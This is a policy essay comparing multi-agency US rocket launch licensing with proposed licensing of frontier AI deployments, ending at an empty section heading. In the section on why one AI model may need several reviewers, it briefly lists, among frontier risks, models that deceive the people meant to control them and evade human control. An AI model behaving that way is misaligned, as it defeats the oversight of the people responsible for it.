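# Multi-agency licensing as a model for approving frontier AI deployments

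## What a launch license is and why AI policy looks to it

Under multi-agency licensing, a company needs a single government permission that depends on findings from several government bodies. The United States regulates private rocket launches this way. A company applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a license. The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation (AST) reviews the danger to the public, the cargo, the insurance and the environmental effects, consults other departments, and then decides whether to grant the license.

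The most capable AI models pose a similar administrative problem. A single release may bear on computer security, biological weapons and nuclear secrets, and no one agency understands all of these. Policymakers can draw on four decades of launch licensing to see how to base a single decision on separate expert judgments, and how that process goes wrong.

### Permission before the fact, liability after it

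A license is government permission that a person or company must have before lawfully starting an activity. The *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984) forbade anyone to launch a rocket within the United States without one. It set a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation and counted each further day of a violation as a new one.

Under liability, by contrast, a company can act without prior approval and pays only if a court later finds that it caused harm. Harmless projects therefore go ahead without delay. But liability depends on victims being able to prove who harmed them and on the company having enough money to pay. A license requires the company to satisfy an official in advance that the risk is acceptable. The drawbacks are that harmless projects wait along with dangerous ones and that the official has to judge a risk before it has caused any harm.

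Under US launch law, the FAA must approve a flight beforehand, and the operator must carry insurance or show that it could otherwise pay for damage. A voluntary safety test, however thorough, imposes neither requirement, since a company that declines the test may still go ahead.

### Private launch before 1984

Between 1963 and 1982, American manufacturers built expendable rockets only under contract to NASA or the Department of Defense, according to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*. The first exception was Space Services, a Houston firm led by the former astronaut Deke Slayton. Its first rocket exploded on the pad in 1981. Its second, Conestoga 1, lifted off from Matagorda Island in Texas on September 9, 1982. *The Launch of Conestoga I* (Hannah, 1982), written by one of the company's leaders, reports that the rocket reached a height of 195 miles and came down 321 miles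 away. It carried 40 gallons of water, according to *On this day in space! Sept. 9, 1982*.

To launch its rocket, the company had to deal with 18 federal agencies and 22 statutes, according to an FAA history published in June 2026. (In 1984, Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole said a company in the same position had to deal with "as many as 17 agencies.") The FAA's only applicable rule was for small rockets flown by hobbyists and scientists. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to license the radio link. The State Department treated the flight as an export because the rocket would come down in international waters. NASA said it had no authority over private launches but reviewed the rocket's technical safety because the agencies with authority lacked the expertise. The process took more than six months and cost about $250,000.

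The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)* attributes the problem to the fact that no agency had the job of licensing launches, rather than simply to the number of agencies involved. Each agency could object on its own grounds, but none was responsible for reaching a decision.

A House bill would have given that job to the Department of Commerce and a Senate bill to the FAA, while others favored the State Department or NASA. In November 1983 President Reagan chose the Department of Transportation, largely because it had experience deregulating airlines and railroads, and he formalized the choice by executive order the following February. Members of Congress and the industry also wanted the choice written into law so that a later president could not change it. When Reagan signed the Commercial Space Launch Act on October 30, 1984, he blamed "fragmentation and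 shared authority" for the earlier trouble (Reagan Library, 1984).

The Act made the Secretary of Transportation responsible for launch licenses and, with stated exceptions, removed the need for any other agency's approval to launch. All existing federal requirements for a launch became requirements for this one license, and the Secretary could drop those that proved unnecessary. The Act also provided that a launch is not an export. The Secretary had to consult the Departments of Defense and State, which would identify the security and foreign policy interests at stake. The FCC kept its power over radio communications, and Commerce its power over satellites that photograph the Earth.

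Congress therefore removed most of the other agencies' separate permits but left their concerns in place. The result is a layered review, in which approval depends on separate findings on matters such as safety, security and the environment, often made with different agencies.

The reform alone did not create an industry, because private companies could not compete with the subsidized space shuttle. The loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 led Reagan to withdraw the shuttle from most commercial work, and the first licensed launch followed in March 1989. The licensing office moved to the FAA in 1995.

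### The five reviews and Part 450

Today's evaluation has five main parts, which the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) sets out:

- **Safety review:** the FAA determines whether the operator can fly without exceeding set limits on the risk to the public.
- **Policy review:** the FAA asks, together with other departments, whether the flight would harm US national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations.
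- **Payload review:** the FAA examines what the rocket carries, unless the payload belongs to the government or falls under the FCC or the Department of Commerce.
- **Financial responsibility:** the operator shows that it could pay for the largest loss that the FAA reasonably expects, usually by buying insurance.
- **Environmental review:** the FAA studies the effects on such things as air, water, wildlife and noise, under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

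The operator must also reach a written agreement with air traffic controllers about closing airspace.

Part 450 of the federal aviation and space regulations now governs these reviews. It replaced four older sets of rules, which covered expendable rocket licensing, launch safety, reusable rockets and other reentries (House Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee, *Risks and Rewards*, 2024). The older rules often prescribed how an operator had to meet a safety requirement, which worked for a small number of similar rockets but worked badly once companies began to land and reuse boosters. In May 2018 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to streamline the system, and the FAA responded with a single set of "performance-based" rules. These rules set a required result, such as a limit on public risk, and leave the operator to show how its vehicle will achieve it.

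Part 450 took effect in March 2021, and since March 2026 it has covered every launch and reentry license. One license can now cover many missions, several versions of a vehicle and more than one site (Smith, 2026, *FAA Moves to Single Licensing Framework for Commercial Space Launches*). But where the rule prescribes no method, FAA staff have to assess whatever method the applicant proposes, and companies have complained about how long this takes. A broader overhaul of the licensing rules is due in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*).

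### Growth in licensed flights

The FAA licensed 14 operations in 2015, according to AVweb's *FAA Sets New Record For Commercial Launch Licenses*, which cites the agency. The FAA's latest forecast lists 64 launches and reentries in fiscal year 2021, 74 in 2022, 113 in 2023, 148 in 2024 and 204 in 2025. Those five years account for 603 of the 982 operations licensed since 1989. No FAA-authorized operation has killed or injured a member of the public.

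Despite the overall growth, licensed launches fell in fiscal 2026, according to SatNews's *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026* (2026). The FAA's high forecast for fiscal 2030 is 385 licensed operations. The White House wants American launch ranges to be able to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by then, according to Space Daily's *The United States recorded 178 rocket launches in 2025* (2026). The White House figure is a target for capacity rather than a forecast of licensed traffic, but the gap between the two numbers is wide enough to explain the political pressure on the licensing office.

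Flight counts are also a poor measure of how many reviews that office can handle. SpaceX made 161 of the 195 licensed launches in fiscal 2025, most of them with a rocket the FAA already knew well. In the five years to March 2026, the agency issued only 14 licenses under Part 450. The license count matters as well as the launch count to anyone who wants to copy the system for AI, because a new AI model may have more in common with a new rocket than with a repeat flight of an old one.

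### Why one AI model may need several reviewers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also required that the model be potentially dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, though they conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use. The difference matters for licensing because officials can compare a model's general abilities with those of other models fairly early, but they may learn whether it is dangerous only from the review itself.

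The dangers that Anderljung and colleagues listed have little in common. A model might help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, or deceive the people meant to control it. The knowledge needed to judge these abilities is scattered across the government. The National Security Agency understands offensive hacking, health agencies oversee work with dangerous pathogens, and the Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models themselves. No department has long experience with models that evade human control.

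Some of these abilities are also useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in or help a defender repair the flaws first, and Anderljung and colleagues thought the defender might gain more. A security agency and an agency charged with promoting industry could weigh the same test result differently and make opposite recommendations.

Reviews of an AI model would also affect one another more than launch reviews usually do. Launch reviews largely concern separate things, such as the vehicle's flight path, the satellite it carries, the company's insurance, and the land around the pad. An AI model's dangerous abilities all reside in the same set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. If a biosecurity reviewer asks for a change and the developer retrains the model to make it, a cybersecurity reviewer who has already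 finished will have assessed the old version rather than the retrained one.

### A license to develop or a license to deploy

A company needs a launch license to launch a rocket, but not to design or build one. AST's rules aim to protect the public, not to ensure that the mission succeeds. The nearest equivalent in AI is a license to deploy, which a developer would need before making a finished model available to others. A license to develop would come earlier, before or during training.

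In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". The word "potentially" reflects the difficulty of licensing development. Before training there is no model to test, and their paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. An official would have to decide based on plans, the developer's security and the amount of computing power involved. The paper suggests computing power as a first, rough sign that a model might turn out to be dangerous.

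The argument for licensing development as well as deployment is that a model can cause harm before release. A thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and a developer can give such a model wide access to its own computers. A deployment license would prevent neither, but it does let reviewers examine the actual product. Anderljung and colleagues envisaged decisions ranging from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release at all. They presented licensing as one option, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that could punish violations, and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. Later proposals disagree over the same choice.

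The comparison with launch is closest at deployment, where the practical question is whether several agencies can each review a model without stalling the process. The 1984 Act gives some reason to think that the number of reviewers alone does not determine this, since Congress cut the number of permits far more than the number of agencies involved in the decision. But a rocket design may fly for many years after its first approval, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. A delay that a launch company can absorb could last longer than the model's time at the frontier.

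## How the FAA and other agencies divide a launch review

Suppose a company wants to launch a satellite that photographs the Earth, on a new rocket, from the Space Force's range at Cape Canaveral. It applies to the FAA, the lead agency, which gathers other agencies' views and issues the decision. The FAA has ten regular partners to consult. Most only give advice, but a few can stop the flight because they issue their own permits or control the launch site.

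### The policy review

Section 450.41 of *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, governs the policy review. Under this section, the FAA must approve a flight unless it would jeopardize US national security, foreign policy interests or international obligations. The FAA consults the Department of Defense about security, the Department of State about foreign policy and treaties, and other agencies with authority over these matters, including NASA.

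The applicant describes the rocket's stages, propellants and thrust, its route, and the places where discarded parts will fall. It must also disclose any foreign ownership stake of 10 percent or more. The FAA normally gives its partner agencies 21 days to review this material, according to the FAA's *The Star Power Behind a Commercial Space Launch License*.

FAA guidance for applicants (2023) describes what partner agencies have objected to. The Departments of Defense and State worry about foreign owners gaining access to sensitive technology. State checks each flight against agreements such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. If a spacecraft could reach the Moon or a planet, NASA often assesses whether it might contaminate the surface.

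When a partner agency raises a problem that would block approval, the FAA must tell the applicant in writing. The applicant can reply in writing or change its application. If the FAA then refuses approval, it must send a notice with its reasons, and the applicant can seek further review. The rule doesn't specify how much detail the first letter must contain, which could matter a great deal when an objection rests on classified information.

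The rule also does not define "jeopardize." The FAA concedes in its guidance that its criteria for policy and payload approvals "are not detailed" and rest on broad considerations. An applicant can calculate whether it meets the safety review's numerical limit on public risk, but in a policy review it can only supply full information early and find out what concerns the reviewers have.

### The payload review

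Section 450.43 covers the rocket's cargo, or payload. The FAA considers the same security, foreign policy and treaty interests as in a policy review, plus public health, public safety and the safety of property. It issues a policy approval unless it finds a danger, but it issues a favorable payload determination only if the launch would not create one, so it has more room to refuse a payload in a doubtful case.

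The applicant lists the payload's owner, size, orbit, hazardous and radioactive materials, planned operations and disposal, and describes any encryption. NASA and the Defense Department often ask about encryption because an intruder who took control of a satellite could steer it into another object. Under the FAA guidance, an operator that uses a common federal encryption standard only has to say so. Where no such standard exists, reviewers have to examine each system.

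A satellite's owner can request the payload review separately, before the launch company files for its license. The FAA can also make findings about a whole class of payloads, such as communications satellites, and then verify each payload before flight. The applicant must report later changes, and the FAA decides whether its earlier finding still holds. The agency tightened the disclosure requirement in March 2024, and its *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* cites the growing complexity and number of payloads.

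When the FAA reviews a launch, it leaves a payload's radio communications to the FCC and Earth-imaging satellites to the Commerce Department. It makes no finding on government payloads, so if a company launches a military satellite under an FAA license, the FAA reviews the rocket and leaves the satellite to the military.

The FAA must still check that a private payload has every permit it needs. If the payload needs no permit from another agency, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries* lets the Secretary of Transportation block a launch that would endanger the public, property, national security or foreign policy.

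### Who has the last word

Consultation requires the lead agency to ask for another agency's view but lets it decide against that view, while concurrence bars it from approving without the other agency's consent. The policy and payload reviews use consultation, so the duty to consult Defense and State, now in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, gives neither department a veto. The Secretary of Transportation holds the power to approve or refuse and has delegated it to the FAA.

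Concurrence and consultation differ most clearly when a partner agency does not reply. Under concurrence, an application cannot proceed until the partner agency replies, so a busy agency can hold up a launch without objecting to it. Under consultation, the lead agency can in principle ask, wait a reasonable time and decide. The drawback of consultation is that an agency with less expertise may overrule one with more.

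In practice, a Secretary of Transportation is unlikely to license a flight that the Secretary of Defense has called a threat to national security, and a serious dispute between them would probably go to the White House. Consultation is therefore likely to matter most for moderate concerns, which the FAA can address with a license condition or a change to the application.

Other agencies do have a firm veto when the company needs a separate approval from them. The imaging satellite in the example needs a radio license from the FCC and an imaging license from Commerce. The FAA cannot make a favorable payload determination until the company has both.

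| Body | Its part in the review | Its power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | National security | Gives advice; can refuse use of its own ranges |
| Department of State | Foreign policy and treaties | Gives advice |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | National security | Gives advice |
| NASA | Effects on NASA's interests; contamination of other worlds | Gives advice; can refuse use of its own sites |
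| FCC | Radio use by satellites and rockets | Issues a separate license |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of Commerce | Private satellites that observe the Earth | Issues a separate license |
| Coast Guard | Flight over navigable waters | Gives advice |
| Department of Energy, National Nuclear Security Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear material on board | Give advice; the Commission also approves some handling before flight |

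The phrase "one license" can mislead because, in the U.S. Code, Congress unified the decision about the flight but left part of the decision about the payload split among agencies.

### Airspace and launch ranges

Some of the coordination happens within the FAA. Its Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, has to keep aircraft away from the rocket's path and areas where debris could fall. The FAA's aviation safety and airports offices may also take part. The space office brings them in before the company files, because a route that is safe for people on the ground may still close a busy air corridor.

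A company launching from Cape Canaveral has to satisfy the Space Force as well as the FAA. The Congressional Research Service notes that launches from federal ranges must follow the safety rules of the agency that runs the range. That agency is responsible for the safety of its own workers and facilities and of other customers' rockets nearby, while the FAA is responsible for the safety of the public. Both need to know where the rocket could go if it failed, so without an agreement between them the company might have to prove the same thing to each.

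In 2015, Congress barred the Secretary of Defense from imposing requirements on licensed operators that duplicate the Secretary of Transportation's or overlap with them in intent. A 2018 amendment lets the Secretary of the Air Force waive the ban to avoid harm to the national security space program, after notifying the Secretary of Transportation.

The FAA can also accept a range's existing safety work instead of requiring new work from the applicant, if the existing work meets Part 450. The FAA's *Legislation & Policies, Regulations & Guidance* lists determinations on how far those requirements are met by the Space Force's main launch units in Florida and California and by NASA's Wallops site in Virginia. It also lists a 2021 agreement with the Air Force and a 2025 agreement with NASA on commercial flights from their ranges. These arrangements save the most work when many companies use the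 same site in similar ways, because the agencies can settle the division of labor once. They help less with a first-of-its-kind operation at a range that rarely hosts private companies.

### Promoting the industry and protecting the public

Congress directed the Department of Transportation, the lead agency, to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches and also to protect the public, property, national security and foreign policy interests. The FAA's space office carries out both duties, which can conflict.

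The Secretary must issue a license when an applicant complies with the rules, but only in a way consistent with safety and security, so an official cannot lawfully disregard a danger to promote the industry. The goal of promotion is more likely to influence judgments such as whether an unfamiliar safety method is good enough or how long to wait for a partner agency's advice.

Congress has separated promotion from regulation in other industries. In 1974 it split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed and regulated nuclear power. In 1996, after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, it removed promotion of the airline industry from the FAA's mission but kept the agency's duty to promote the commercial space industry.

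There is a reasonable case for letting the licensing office keep its duty to promote launches, because that duty gives it a reason to remove requirements that cost money without making anyone safer. A regulator concerned only with accidents may not have that reason. Departments such as Defense and State also take part in the review to raise security and foreign policy concerns, but they mostly give advice, so they only partly check a lead agency that leans toward approval.

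The Congressional Research Service describes proposals to move the space office out of the FAA, either into the Secretary of Transportation's office or into a separate agency within the department. The move could give the office more attention and status, but it would not by itself remove the conflict between promoting the launch industry and regulating it, since the same officials would still do both. A similar problem would arise if the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and houses CAISI, became the lead agency for AI models.

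### Varda's capsule

Varda Space Industries, a California company, built a capsule about three feet across to make pharmaceuticals in orbit and return them to Earth. For its first mission, W-1, Varda planned to land the capsule at the Utah Test and Training Range, a military site in the desert.

The FAA and the Air Force began working together before launch. The *Draft Environmental Assessment for Reentry, Landing, and Recovery Operations* (2023) came out in March, with the FAA as lead agency and the Air Force as a cooperating agency. Varda's capsule launched on June 12, 2023, according to a later FAA environmental document. It flew as a payload on a SpaceX rocket, and Varda did not yet have a reentry license.

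Varda hoped to land its capsule on September 5 or 7. The Air Force refused to let it use the range, citing its "overall safety, risk and impact analysis", and called the FAA's licensing decision a "separate process" (Futurism, 2023). The FAA denied the reentry license in early September, according to Ars Technica's *Varda looks to Australia after delays in obtaining US reentry approval* (2023), and the capsule stayed in orbit.

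The two decisions were legally separate, as the Air Force said, but Varda needed both to land its capsule. A reentry applicant has to identify its landing site, and the danger to the public depends on what lies around that site and along the route to it. The FAA had no landing site to approve unless Varda could use the Utah range, and the capsule could not lawfully land there without an FAA license. No official had authority over both decisions or a duty to decide which agency should act first.

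That fall Varda reached an agreement with a private range in Australia for later missions. Those missions would no longer involve the US military range, but they would still need an FAA license, because an American company needs one even to reenter a vehicle abroad.

The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024), issued on February 14, allowed Varda a single reentry, to the Utah range only. Varda had to carry $10 million in liability insurance and arrange for an archaeological monitor during recovery. The capsule landed on February 21, more than eight months after launch and over five months after the original target.

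The delay also had causes other than mutual dependence. The Air Force cited risk, the operation was new to both agencies, and Varda may have needed longer to make its safety case. But launching before reentry was approved made the delay more serious. A capsule in low orbit has limited fuel and will eventually come down, and this one was built to reach the ground intact.

In April 2024 the FAA announced in a notice that it would no longer approve the launch of a reentry vehicle traveling to orbit as a payload unless the operator already had permission to return it to Earth. The notice changed FAA policy but not the text of Part 450. Section 450.43 already required a payload to have all its permits, and the FAA now counts the reentry license among them.

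The new policy prevents a company from stranding a capsule in orbit. It does not speed up decisions by a range and the FAA, so a capsule like Varda's would now wait on the ground. That is still an improvement, because the company can store the capsule safely there and change it if reviewers find a fault. The same reasoning applies to publishing an AI model's weights. Once other people have copied the weights, a reviewer who finds a danger cannot recall them, so approval has to come before publication.

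### Reflect Orbital's mirror

In Varda's case, two agencies had authority over the same landing. Reflect Orbital's raised the opposite problem. The company wants to sell sunlight at night by reflecting it from orbit onto chosen places on the ground. Its planned test satellite, Earendil-1, would carry a large, steerable thin-film mirror. The company needed an FCC license for the radio links that would control the satellite and return its data.

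The application drew more than 1,800 letters from individuals, along with objections from astronomers and environmental groups. The American Astronomical Society warned that the light could ruin observations, damage telescope detectors and injure the eyes of people looking through larger telescopes. It formally petitioned the FCC to deny the license.

On July 9, 2026, the FCC granted the mirror a two-year license. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) reviews radio interference and space debris in detail. The agency set limits on particular frequencies and ground stations to protect other satellites. It accepted a calculated 1-in-119,400 risk that falling debris would hurt someone, well below its limit of 1 in 10,000. But it found the mirror's other effects "beyond the scope" of its authority.

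The FCC had serious legal reasons for stopping there. The Communications Act gives it power over radio, and courts have repeatedly overturned FCC rules that strayed too far from that subject. It has reviewed debris since 2004 on the theory that collisions in orbit would disrupt satellite communications. The brightness of a mirror has no similar link to radio. If the FCC had imposed conditions to protect astronomers, Reflect Orbital would have had a good chance of overturning them in court.

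The FCC's treatment of the public interest is harder to defend. It counted the value of testing an innovative technology in favor of the license, but treated most of the technology's possible harms as outside its remit. It also said that the harms were unlikely and that the benefits outweighed them. But an agency that believes it has no power to impose conditions has little reason to investigate such harms closely, and that part of the decision gave the objectors nothing they could enforce.

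The FAA's payload review may fill only part of the gap. Its reserve power to block a payload, read literally, applies only where no permit is required, and Earendil-1 required one for its radio. The FAA's own regulation is broader. It excludes only the aspects of a payload that the FCC or Commerce regulates, so the FAA might still be able to consider the mirror. Even then, the FAA could act only to protect the interests listed in the rule, which might cover an eye injury or a ruined detector but probably not a spoiled observation.

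The American Astronomical Society argued that, "in the absence of another licensing agency", the FCC should have considered every effect of the satellite's use (Zhang, 2026, *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*). Taylor Jordan, who heads the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, agreed that the license had left a question open, telling a House committee that the FCC "did not answer the question about in-space activities". The astronomers wanted the FCC to look further, but Jordan wanted his own office to provide the missing review.

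In March 2026, the Office of Space Commerce proposed a joint review for new kinds of mission that existing rules do not clearly cover. A company would file one application for review by several agencies. The office's *OSC Releases Updated Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026) says the FAA and FCC would keep their legal duties but could coordinate their permissions through the same process. The office would presume approval and generally decide within 120 days, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process*. Companies had until October 5 to volunteer for a pilot.

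Breaking Defense's *Industry bullish on DoC draft license process for novel space activities* (2026) reported that the certificate would be voluntary because Commerce would need authority from Congress to impose a new requirement. Jordan said the office intends to consider effects on astronomy, but a company that expected a difficult review could decline to apply, and its mission might be the one that most needed examination. *Cleared for Launch*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, argues that Commerce appears to be avoiding the normal process for making regulations and that other agencies might copy the method. According to the law firm Pillsbury, earlier attempts to close the gap, including a House bill, stalled.

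### Overlap, gap and circular dependence

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that Congress often divides authority among agencies in this way and that merging the agencies will not solve the resulting problems. They favored tools such as mandatory consultation, written agreements and joint rulemaking, and judged them by efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. Launch licensing already uses mandatory consultation and written agreements extensively. How well they work depends on which of three faults is present.

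Agency reviews can overlap, as when the FAA and a military range both examine what happens if a rocket fails. This can waste time or leave a company facing inconsistent demands. Freeman and Rossi pointed out that shared authority also has benefits, since a second agency may bring different expertise or catch an error. It therefore makes sense to remove repeated paperwork before removing the second reviewer. The FAA does this when it accepts a range's safety work but checks that the work meets Part 450. For an AI model, a lead agency could accept another agency's test of hacking ability if both had agreed beforehand on the method and the model version.

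A gap occurs when something important falls outside every agency's authority. Consultation does little to help, because the lead agency may have no power to act on the advice it receives about a harm. Gaps are also harder to detect than overlaps, because a company will complain about having to submit the same analysis twice but has no reason to complain about a review that nobody carries out. The mirror attracted attention partly because the FCC takes public comments. A classified or confidential review of an AI model would give outsiders much less opportunity to notice an omission.

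Gaps in authority may also become more common in space licensing. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes the FCC's Reflect Orbital decision and the FAA's proposal to waive most environmental review as part of the same trend, in which both agencies limit themselves to the interests Congress specifically assigned to them. Narrower reviews may be faster, but they make it more important that some agency has authority over whatever remains. New abilities of AI models may not fit any existing agency's subject, so a system of specialist reviewers would also need a reserve power to review what the specialists do not cover. The launch statute shows that the wording of such a power matters. If the power applies only when no other permit is required, needing a permit for one minor feature could exempt the rest of the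 product from it.

Circular dependence occurs when each of two agencies needs the other's decision before it can usefully make its own. One of them has to be able to give a provisional answer, such as "this site is acceptable if the FAA licenses the reentry", so that the other can proceed; asking both to hurry may achieve little. A lead agency can also set the order of decisions and refer a deadlock to a more senior official. But naming a lead agency is not enough by itself. In Varda's case, the FAA led the environmental assessment but had no power to make the Air Force open its range.

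## How safety is judged for rockets, and what could be measured for AI models

Unlike the policy and payload reviews, the safety review ends by comparing the operator's estimate of the risk with numerical limits, and the FAA must accept the method behind that estimate. AI policy has no agreed equivalent of these limits, so it matters which parts of the rocket calculation depend on facts about rockets and which parts an AI reviewer could reuse.

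### The steps of the safety review

Under Part 450 (eCFR), an operator starts with a functional hazard analysis. Its engineers list the failures that could endanger the public, identify the systems critical to safety, and place the important events on a timeline. Timing matters because a steering fault ten seconds after liftoff threatens the area around the launch site, while the same fault several minutes later may threaten people on another continent.

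The operator then chooses a way to control the danger in each phase of flight. A small rocket may lack the energy to leave an area the operator has cleared of people, which counts as physical containment. Crews launching an unguided rocket can adjust its aim for the wind. Large rockets usually rely on flight abort, in which a safety system ends the flight, often by destroying the rocket, if it strays past preset limits.

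If these methods do not control the danger well enough, the operator must do a more detailed flight hazard analysis. This covers software, human error, design faults, reused parts and how they interact. The operator must show by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that any condition that could kill or seriously injure members of the public is "extremely remote".

A flight safety analysis estimates the risk that remains. Analysts model how the vehicle could fail, where the pieces would land and how many people would be there. They compare the results with the limits in section 450.101, which apply to each launch:

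| Who or what the limit protects | What the operator calculates | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 0.0001 |
| Any one member of the public | Chance of death or serious injury | 1 in 1 million |
| Workers at neighboring operations, as a group | Expected casualties | 0.0002 |
| Any one of those workers | Chance of death or serious injury | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Chance of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in 1 million |
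| Critical assets | Chance that the asset stops working | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |

The casualty limits cover falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects, such as windows that shatter far from an explosion. They apply to an orbital flight from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit. Separate limits of the same size apply to reentry.

The limit for critical assets gives the Department of Defense more influence than it has in the policy review. The FAA must accept the Secretary of Defense's decision that an asset is critical to national security. The Secretary cannot use this power to veto a launch, but can use it to make the launch meet a stricter numerical test.

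### A worked calculation

Expected casualties are the average number of people outside the operation whom a flight would kill or seriously injure. The FAA's *Expected Casualty Calculations*, an older guidance document, defines the total as the sum of the expected casualties from every possible event in the mission. For one area under the flight path, a simple version of the calculation is:

expected casualties = chance of a failure over the area × area of lethal debris × people per square kilometer

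Suppose a rocket has a 0.02 chance of failing over a rural area with 5 people per square kilometer, and the falling pieces would be lethal across a total of 0.001 square kilometers. The expected number of casualties is 0.02 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0001, which equals the limit. This means an average of one casualty per 10,000 such flights.

Now suppose the route also crosses a town with 50 people per square kilometer, where the chance of failure is only 0.002. The town adds 0.002 × 0.001 × 50, which is another 0.0001. The total is now twice the limit, so the operator would have to change the route, make the rocket more reliable or reduce the danger in another way.

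The limit for individuals prevents an operator from concentrating the risk on a few people. If the rural area in the example covers 100 square kilometers, 500 people share the risk and each faces a 1 in 5 million chance of harm. If it covers only 10 square kilometers, 50 people share the risk and each faces a 1 in 500,000 chance. That is twice the individual limit, even though the expected casualties are still 0.0001.

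The formula is simple, but an operator needs failure rates, debris models and population maps to use it, and all three can be wrong. Analysts can use a rocket's own failure record if it has flown hundreds of times, but they have to estimate a new rocket's reliability partly from other vehicles. A debris model has to predict how the rocket would break up and how far the wind would carry the pieces. Population maps go out of date and may not show who is outdoors at the time of launch.

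The rules for choosing a launch site show how a regulator can deal with missing data. According to the copy of the federal regulations on the website CustomsMobile, the casualty estimate for a site assumes a failure probability of 0.10. It uses US census data near the site and allows a 1990 world population database for areas farther away. In the rural example, a failure probability of 0.10 would raise the result to 0.0005, five times the flight limit. A cautious assumption like this lets a regulator decide before good data exist, but it can also rule out a safe project.

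When the FAA adopted the 0.0001 limit in 2016, it wrote the number with one significant digit to reflect the uncertainty in such calculations. Part 450 requires operators to use statistically valid methods whose results match, or are more cautious than, the evidence from past accidents and tests. The FAA can request enough material to run its own analysis.

Because the limit applies to each flight, the total risk can grow as the number of flights increases. If all 204 operations in fiscal 2025 had run exactly at the limit, they would have produced about 0.02 expected casualties, or one every 50 years at that rate. With 1,000 flights a year, there would be one every ten years. In a 2014 presentation, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the 0.0001 limit after comparing launches with aviation. One of its criteria was that the limit should lead to no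 statistically expected public casualties for many years. Whether the limit meets that criterion depends on how many rockets fly.

### Guarding against rare disasters

An average does not show how many people a single accident could kill. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 1 million chance of killing 100 people both equal 0.0001 expected casualties, but most people would not regard them as the same risk.

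Part 450 therefore requires separate protection against "high consequence events", such as an accident with many casualties. An operator can use flight abort, demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties. Conditional expected casualties are the average number of casualties if the failure happens, so a low chance of failure does not reduce them.

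In the rural example, the conditional figure is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. The flight meets the ordinary limit, but this figure is five times the conditional limit, so the operator would need flight abort or demonstrated reliability. If it chose flight abort, Part 450 would allow a less demanding standard for the safety system because the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01. Above 0.01, the rule requires a highly reliable system.

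A low risk estimate does not excuse an operator from required safety measures. Ground Based Space Matters' *The FAA Requires both Positive Safety Controls and Risk Caps* (2017) explains that the FAA's earlier rules for expendable rockets required operators to keep risk below a cap and, separately, to use safety controls. Military and NASA ranges may sometimes have waived a design or testing requirement for a flight termination system because the calculated risk was low. Requiring both is sensible when the inputs are uncertain, because a working termination system still protects people if analysts have underestimated the chance of failure. The case for requiring both is stronger for AI models, since estimates of their risk are much less certain.

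### Why freedom of method needs expert reviewers

Under the FAA's performance-based rules, each company develops its own "means of compliance", its method for showing that it meets a requirement. For example, the rules require a valid flight safety analysis, but companies can use different debris models.

For some subjects, the FAA must accept the method before it will accept the application. These include flight safety analysis, highly reliable flight safety systems, lightning and toxic hazards. A company can depart from many of the requirements if it "clearly and convincingly" shows that its alternative is equally safe, but not from the main risk limits.

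This freedom lets companies use new technology without waiting for a new rule, but it makes the reviewer's job harder. An official reviewing a new debris model has to decide whether the model is sound, for instance whether it underestimates the number of small fragments, while an official enforcing a detailed rule can check whether a company ran the prescribed test and got the required result. Judging a debris model takes someone who could have built a similar one, and a shortage of such people in the FAA's space office can delay a license. The FAA can limit repeat reviews by approving a component or process once and not examining it again when a company uses it within the approved scope.

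The same choice arises for AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better to new technology but cost more to enforce.

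They recommended starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee developers, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The rules would probably become more specific as knowledge improved. They reasoned that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Launch licensing suggests some caution about regulators' ability to make those judgments. The FAA adopted performance-based rules after decades of experience with rockets, and it was still slow to assess unfamiliar methods. An AI regulator that began with broad principles would need its best experts at the start, when it would probably have the fewest.

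### The rule proposals of October and November 2026

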